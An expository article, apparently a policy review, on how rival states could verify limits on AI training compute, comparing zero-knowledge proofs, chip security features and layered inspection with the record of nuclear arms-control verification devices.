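For an AI model, *w* would include the parameters, *x* might be a question and *y* the answer. To check a training step, *x* and *y* could be hashes of the model before and after the step, while the model and the data stay secret.

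Such proofs are possible partly because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of the operations in a language model come from multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose that the host claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where this time *C* is a matrix and all three have 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication would take about 2 × 10^12 operations. The inspector can instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

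*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This takes about 6 × 10^8 operations, over 3,000 times fewer. A wrong *C* will almost never pass if the numbers in *r* come from a large enough range. The inspector sees the matrices in this simple test. A zero-knowledge system applies related tests to numbers that the host has committed to but never shows.

A proof takes little computation for the inspector to check but a great deal for the host to produce. Cankaya reports that ZKML, an early system, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory for a model with 81 million parameters. In 2024 the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The same chip can run the pass itself in less than a second, so the proof took roughly a thousand times longer.

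Random sampling reduces the computation needed, because the inspector doesn't have to check every answer. One chip can produce about 108 such proofs a day, so 100 chips, or 0.05 per cent of a data centre with 200,000, can produce about 10,800. If all of those proofs are valid, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the declared answers are false. Cankaya calculates from zkLLM's results on smaller models that each proof would take about ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger. The same number of proofs would then require 0.5 per cent of the chips, but nobody has measured a proof at that size.

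Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Liu and Sharma think existing ones are usually too slow. They cite zkDL, which needs just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one update of a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours. The true figure would probably be far higher, because large language models also process much more data in each update. Even Open-1B used 4.7 million tokens per update. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang were more hopeful in their June 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

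Rounding is another obstacle, besides speed. Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, but AI chips round fractions, so zkLLM proves a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed. The difference has little effect on the quality of the model's answers, but it could change the result enough that it no longer matches a recorded hash. To get an exact match, the proof would have to include every rounding step in the right order, and Cankaya regards this as an open problem.

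The usual methods also reveal the model's design, such as its number of layers, because the design is part of the public calculation. Researchers have found a way to hide it for one family of networks common in image recognition. A company whose main advantage is its language model's design would need a similar method before it could give such proofs to a rival state. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement for the sealed room if they become efficient and exact enough.

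## How far the nuclear record applies to AI chips

No rival states have yet tried sealed rooms, neutral data centres or mathematical proofs on each other's AI computers. The best evidence of how rival states treat monitoring equipment that one side could rig still comes from nuclear arms control. The table compares the main nuclear devices with two AI proposals. Its last column shows whether a device has worked in tests, been accepted by experts on both sides, or gone into use under an agreement.

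| Device | Question | Secrets at risk | Complexity | Builder | Main checks | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | Was there an underground explosion? | Few | Sensor and signing unit | Common specifications; usually the host operates them | Signatures and other stations' records | In service, though the 1996 treaty is not in force |
| CargoScan | Is this the permitted missile? | Missile design | X-ray source and ordinary computers | Inspector | Host's shields and radiation detectors; opened canisters | Used under the INF Treaty |
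| Neutron counters | Is the count as expected? | Few | Gas tubes and a commercial counter | Usually the inspector | Calibration sources; partial dismantling | Used under three treaties |
| Los Alamos machine | Does the object have six agreed attributes? | Weapon design | Small computers | Host | Runs on unclassified samples | Worked on a real weapon component |
| AVNG | Does it have three agreed attributes? | Weapon design | Two computers and ready-made modules | Host, with the inspector's money | Documents, video and known plutonium sources | Worked on test sources |
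| UK–Norway barrier | Are the contents as declared? | Weapon design | Simple electronics | Both sides together | Joint design | Built as a prototype |
| TRIS | Does the object match a reference warhead? | Weapon design | Computer in two separate parts | An American laboratory | American tests only | Worked, but no foreign inspector relied on it |
| IBX II | Does the object match a template? | Weapon design | 1970s processor and two new cards | University researchers | Comparison with published circuits (planned) | Worked on laboratory sources |
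| Bubble detectors | Do two objects stop neutrons equally? | Weapon design, if a test goes wrong | No electronics in the detector | University researchers | Random pairing of detectors and objects | Worked on metal cubes |
| Guarantee processor (AI) | Did training stay below the cap? | Models, data and working methods | Processor that reads an AI chip's traffic | Both blocs jointly, or one each | Watched factories and sampled chips | Proposed |
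| Paired devices (AI) | Does declared work explain the traffic? | Models and customers' data | Programmable chips and optical splitters | Each side builds its own | Each side checks the other's output | Simulated in software |

The devices that entered service kept most of the host's secrets out of the electronics, and inspectors could check at least some readings against other evidence. No device that had to hide a weapon's design from the inspector got past testing. Complexity alone does not explain this difference, because CargoScan entered service with ordinary commercial computers, while the much simpler IBX II never left the laboratory.

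However, every device in service was used under an agreement, and none of the warhead devices had one. Every device in the table that both sides accepted also entered service, perhaps because governments decide whether to accept a device only when an agreement requires it. There are too few cases to tell how much of the difference comes from the secrets and how much from the lack of treaties.

### Failed attempts and missing attempts

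The narrowest version of the failure claim is Kütt and Glaser's finding that no information barrier for warheads had become widely accepted by 2019. It holds up well, since nothing in the table contradicts it.

The broader versions have less support. The computers at Votkinsk and the counters used under New START are exceptions to Cankaya's claim about treaty electronics in general, although neither had to hide a weapon's design. The forum post's claim about failed American–Russian talks has the least support, given the AVNG's history.

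A clear technical failure would require an inspector to take a copy of the device home, examine it in private and conclude that it could still contain a hidden switch. Neither the Trilateral Initiative nor the UK–Norway project is known to have reached that point. Glaser and colleagues reported that technical doubts still played a part. Governments may have been slower to propose limits on warheads because they doubted that anyone could verify such limits.

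The altered cells that Puschner's team missed and the weakness of Vavrek's test on information barriers are better evidence for pessimism than treaty history, because they would be just as discouraging if a treaty had depended on the device.

### Where AI is harder

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), about 19 million times as many as the processor in the IBX II. The circuit that enforces a treaty could be much smaller. Ansari describes a proposed security block of about 40,000 transistors that would disable part of an AI chip unless someone renewed its licence. An examiner could plausibly memorise such a circuit, but the design scatters 10,000 copies across the chip, and the examiner would also have to rule out changes to the surrounding circuits. Ansari doubts that such a small block has enough room for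 defences against attackers who read secrets from its power use.

Software adds to the difficulty because it changes. The AVNG's designers kept its software small enough for Russian officials to test exhaustively. Seven and a half years passed between the contract and the demonstration. A guarantee processor that needed an update every three months would receive 30 in that time, and both sides would want to check each one.

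Nuclear inspectors have also had to protect commercial secrets. According to a 1998 IAEA report quoted in Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the agency knew of no substantiated leak of confidential inspection data since 1970. States have even let the agency put cameras near sensitive uranium-enrichment centrifuges. But a stolen AI model is easier to use than a stolen warhead design, because the model runs on any suitable computer, while building the warhead still requires plutonium. A device that recomputes training has to handle the model itself, so the IAEA's record offers only limited reassurance.

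AI computing also leaves less evidence than nuclear work. In Iran, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three sites that the government had not declared. If a host removed the chips from a secret data centre, swabs from the building would not show inspectors what the chips had trained.

Finally, the treaty's limit would soon be out of date. A kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous as when the parties agreed the threshold, but developers keep getting more capability from the same number of operations. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in the original training. A ban on runs above 10^25 operations would therefore miss many changes to existing models.

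### Where AI is easier

An inspector can check a declared training step by rerunning it. Inspectors at Votkinsk had a similar check on CargoScan, and doubts about it mattered less because they could look inside a canister. Nobody could open a warhead to check an information barrier's green light. Of the arguments that AI is easier to verify, the one from rerunning has the most support from the nuclear cases, because rerunning provides the independent check that the warhead devices lacked. The rerun must still reproduce the original results exactly or nearly so, on a computer the inspector trusts.

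A data centre also produces millions of records, so the inspector can choose a few thousand at random. The INF Treaty's inspectors gained assurance the same way, by choosing which canisters to open. Computer records have the further advantage of lasting. Cankaya points out that an inspector can re-examine old ones with better software, so a cheater would have to guess which tricks that software will recognise.

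Nuclear verification provides a good but narrow precedent for using cryptography. A hash of a training record, like the signatures on seismic stations' data, exposes later changes, but the inspector still has to find out whether the original record was true.

The small number of chip makers has no close nuclear equivalent, since Baker describes uranium sources and nuclear facilities as relatively decentralised. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. This concentration makes new chips easier to count, but it also means that a single compromised factory could put the same trojan into a large share of them.

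### Baker's case for preparation

Baker is the most optimistic of the writers who take the nuclear record as a guide. He reviewed agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, American–Soviet and American–Russian arms limits, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. The seismic and air-sampling network, for example, detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

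Baker acknowledges that these systems faced few known attempts to cheat, and successful cheating might remain secret. Under the three American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties with extensive inspections, he counts only one allegation of serious secret cheating. In that case, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. He tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate, but he gives particular credit to national means such as satellites, so the case is weak evidence of whether a shared device would have caught the missile.

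Baker then lists the main objections that states would raise to checks on AI chips and looks for a nuclear case in which states overcame an objection at least as serious:

- **Secrecy:** Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.
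- **Cost:** By Baker's rough calculations, inspecting large AI data centres would cost less than, or about as much as, the inspections that states accept under agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons.
- **Lack of precedent:** The IAEA began with research reactors before it inspected other facilities, and Washington and Moscow allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

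He concludes that two preparations would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to ones that states managed in nuclear arms control. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and states would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later.

The first preparation is itself in dispute. Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control offers "no obvious analogues" to checking software or hardware. His cases are good evidence that states will tolerate intrusion and expense once they have a method they trust, but not that engineers will find one.

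### Cankaya's hurry and Ansari's timetable

Cankaya's case for largely giving up on shared chips depends on urgency as well as history. He wants a system that the parties can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of the hardware's cost. A jointly designed AI chip would take years even if both sides trusted it completely, so his argument from urgency holds despite the weaknesses in his account of the nuclear record.

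He also needs less than perfect detection. If *p* is the chance of being caught, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating, a rational host will not cheat when

*p* × *C* > *G*

If the penalty for being caught is 20 times the gain from cheating, *G*, any chance of detection above 5 per cent is enough to deter the host. But if the host expected a secret model to give it a lasting military lead, *G* might be so large that no realistic penalty would deter it.

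Ansari examined 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware and rated each on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. The mechanisms that treaties need most tend to be the least mature. Counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained and building off-switches into hardware still require research. Cloud companies' billing records are available now but are of little use for a treaty, since a host government could order its companies to falsify them.

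The pattern has exceptions among Ansari's six core treaty mechanisms. On-site inspection can be deployed now, and controls on chip-making supplies and equipment are partly in force. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, not a survey of experts, and secret research may be further along.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Work that started in 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. The concentration of chip manufacturing would let governments insist on these controls, but Ansari expects it to weaken between about 2032 and 2036. On this rough timetable, a long delay could make the controls impossible to impose.

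The study also proposes designing chips so that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find, which is easier than making chips that nobody can tamper with. A state with a specialised laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical.

Nuclear practice supports this standard, since New START and its predecessors relied on seals, joint storage and inspection rather than on tamper-proof counters. But a seal can reveal only tampering that happens after someone applies it. Ansari regards a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture as the more serious threat from a state, and a chip with such a backdoor would arrive with its seal intact.

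### Six layers of evidence

If no single device is reliable enough, the parties can combine several kinds of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with four colleagues in 2025, proposes six layers:

1. Security features in the AI chips record what the chips do.
2. Network taps copy data that pass between chips.
3. Outside sensors measure such things as power use, and secured computers check whether the declared work explains the readings.
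4. Whistleblower programmes protect and reward staff who report violations.
5. Interviewers question staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies use spies, intercepted signals and computer intrusions.

In a full version, each layer would check four things: that the host has described its declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres are doing no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheater will exploit whichever check is weakest. If the layers together catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the cheater will hide a data centre and face a 30 per cent risk of being caught.

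Baker and his colleagues call the layers "largely independent", and the chance of missing a violation depends heavily on whether they are. Suppose each of the six layers misses a violation half the time. If they all fail independently, the chance that a violation escapes all six is (1/2)^6, or about 1.6 per cent. If the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the three that depend on people, but the two groups fail independently of each other, the chance is (1/2)^2, or 25 per cent.

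The technical layers are partly independent. A power meter outside a chip can contradict a false report from the chip. But taps and sensors need processors to analyse what they collect, and those processors could share a manufacturer, a design flaw or a guarded room. The paper also questions the security features in current AI chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in comparable Intel and AMD technologies. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

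The three human layers share a different weakness. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies all work better when many people know about a violation and some are willing to talk. A small, loyal team could defeat all three, although intercepted signals might still expose it. The human and hardware layers are more independent of each other than the layers within each group are, because a trojan in a chip cannot stop an engineer from talking. That independence would shrink in Cankaya's worst case, in which one government controls both the hardware and the people who work on it.

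### Chips that nobody has declared

The technical layers are weakest against hidden data centres, because inspectors must find a building before they can attach a tap or a power meter to it. The paper proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards, or building chips and servers that block unapproved work. A stockpile of older chips could escape both measures. Baker and his colleagues accept that locks on chips would help only after someone had found the chip factories and perhaps the older data centres, probably with satellites and human sources.

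Nuclear inspectors have failed in this way before. Until the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and it missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme in buildings next to some of those facilities. Inspectors could have missed it even with instruments that worked perfectly. After the programme came to light in 1991, the agency gained broader powers to look for undeclared sites.

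*How to Catch a GPU* breaks AI verification into three problems: preventing violations in monitored data centres, keeping new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. The eight proposals it compares concentrate on the first. If monitoring leaves doubts about a known data centre, inspectors can have it switched off and check that it stays off. This last resort would be reliable and requires no trusted chip, but the host would lose the use of its computers.

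There is no such fallback for hidden chips, which become harder to find as the treaty's threshold falls. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, which could carry out 10^25 operations in about a month. A thousand chips could do the same in ten months at a site using about one megawatt, and satellites might well miss it.

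Those thousand chips would be about one in 20,000 of the world's leading AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. But its catalogue of data centres covers only large sites and accounts for 15 per cent of the total. A government with inspectors and spies should do better than a research institute using public sources, but it would be looking for deliberately hidden sites.

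### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections were valuable, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. Daley argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from seismology. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

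Daley draws three warnings from this history. Information that proves compliance often comes mixed with secrets, better monitoring can also mean better spying, and politicians decide how much verification is adequate. He thinks these problems would reinforce one another in AI. A host that fears spying would restrict what the inspector can see, which would leave more doubt. Opponents of the treaty would use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would make the host more afraid of spying.

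The test-ban debate shows how a real technical problem can feed this cycle. Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity weakens the shaking that reaches distant seismometers. Opponents of a ban stressed how much a cheater might hide this way, while supporters pointed to the difficulty of digging the cavity and keeping everything else secret. Critics of an AI treaty could argue as the ban's opponents did about every imaginable hardware trojan.

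The quick settlement of the CargoScan dispute suggests that the cycle can be broken, although the experts at Votkinsk worked under a treaty that both governments had already accepted. Daley's argument also assumes that both sides want early warning of each other's progress. A country that expects a small lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to join.

To slow the cycle, Daley recommends that designers separate the answer about compliance from everything else a monitor could reveal, and let the host check what the monitor collected and kept. He also recommends that experts from both sides test equipment together before governments commit to negotiating positions. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It developed and tested ideas that were later used in the monitoring system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. Its work took two decades, and Daley thinks an AI version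 would have to move much faster.
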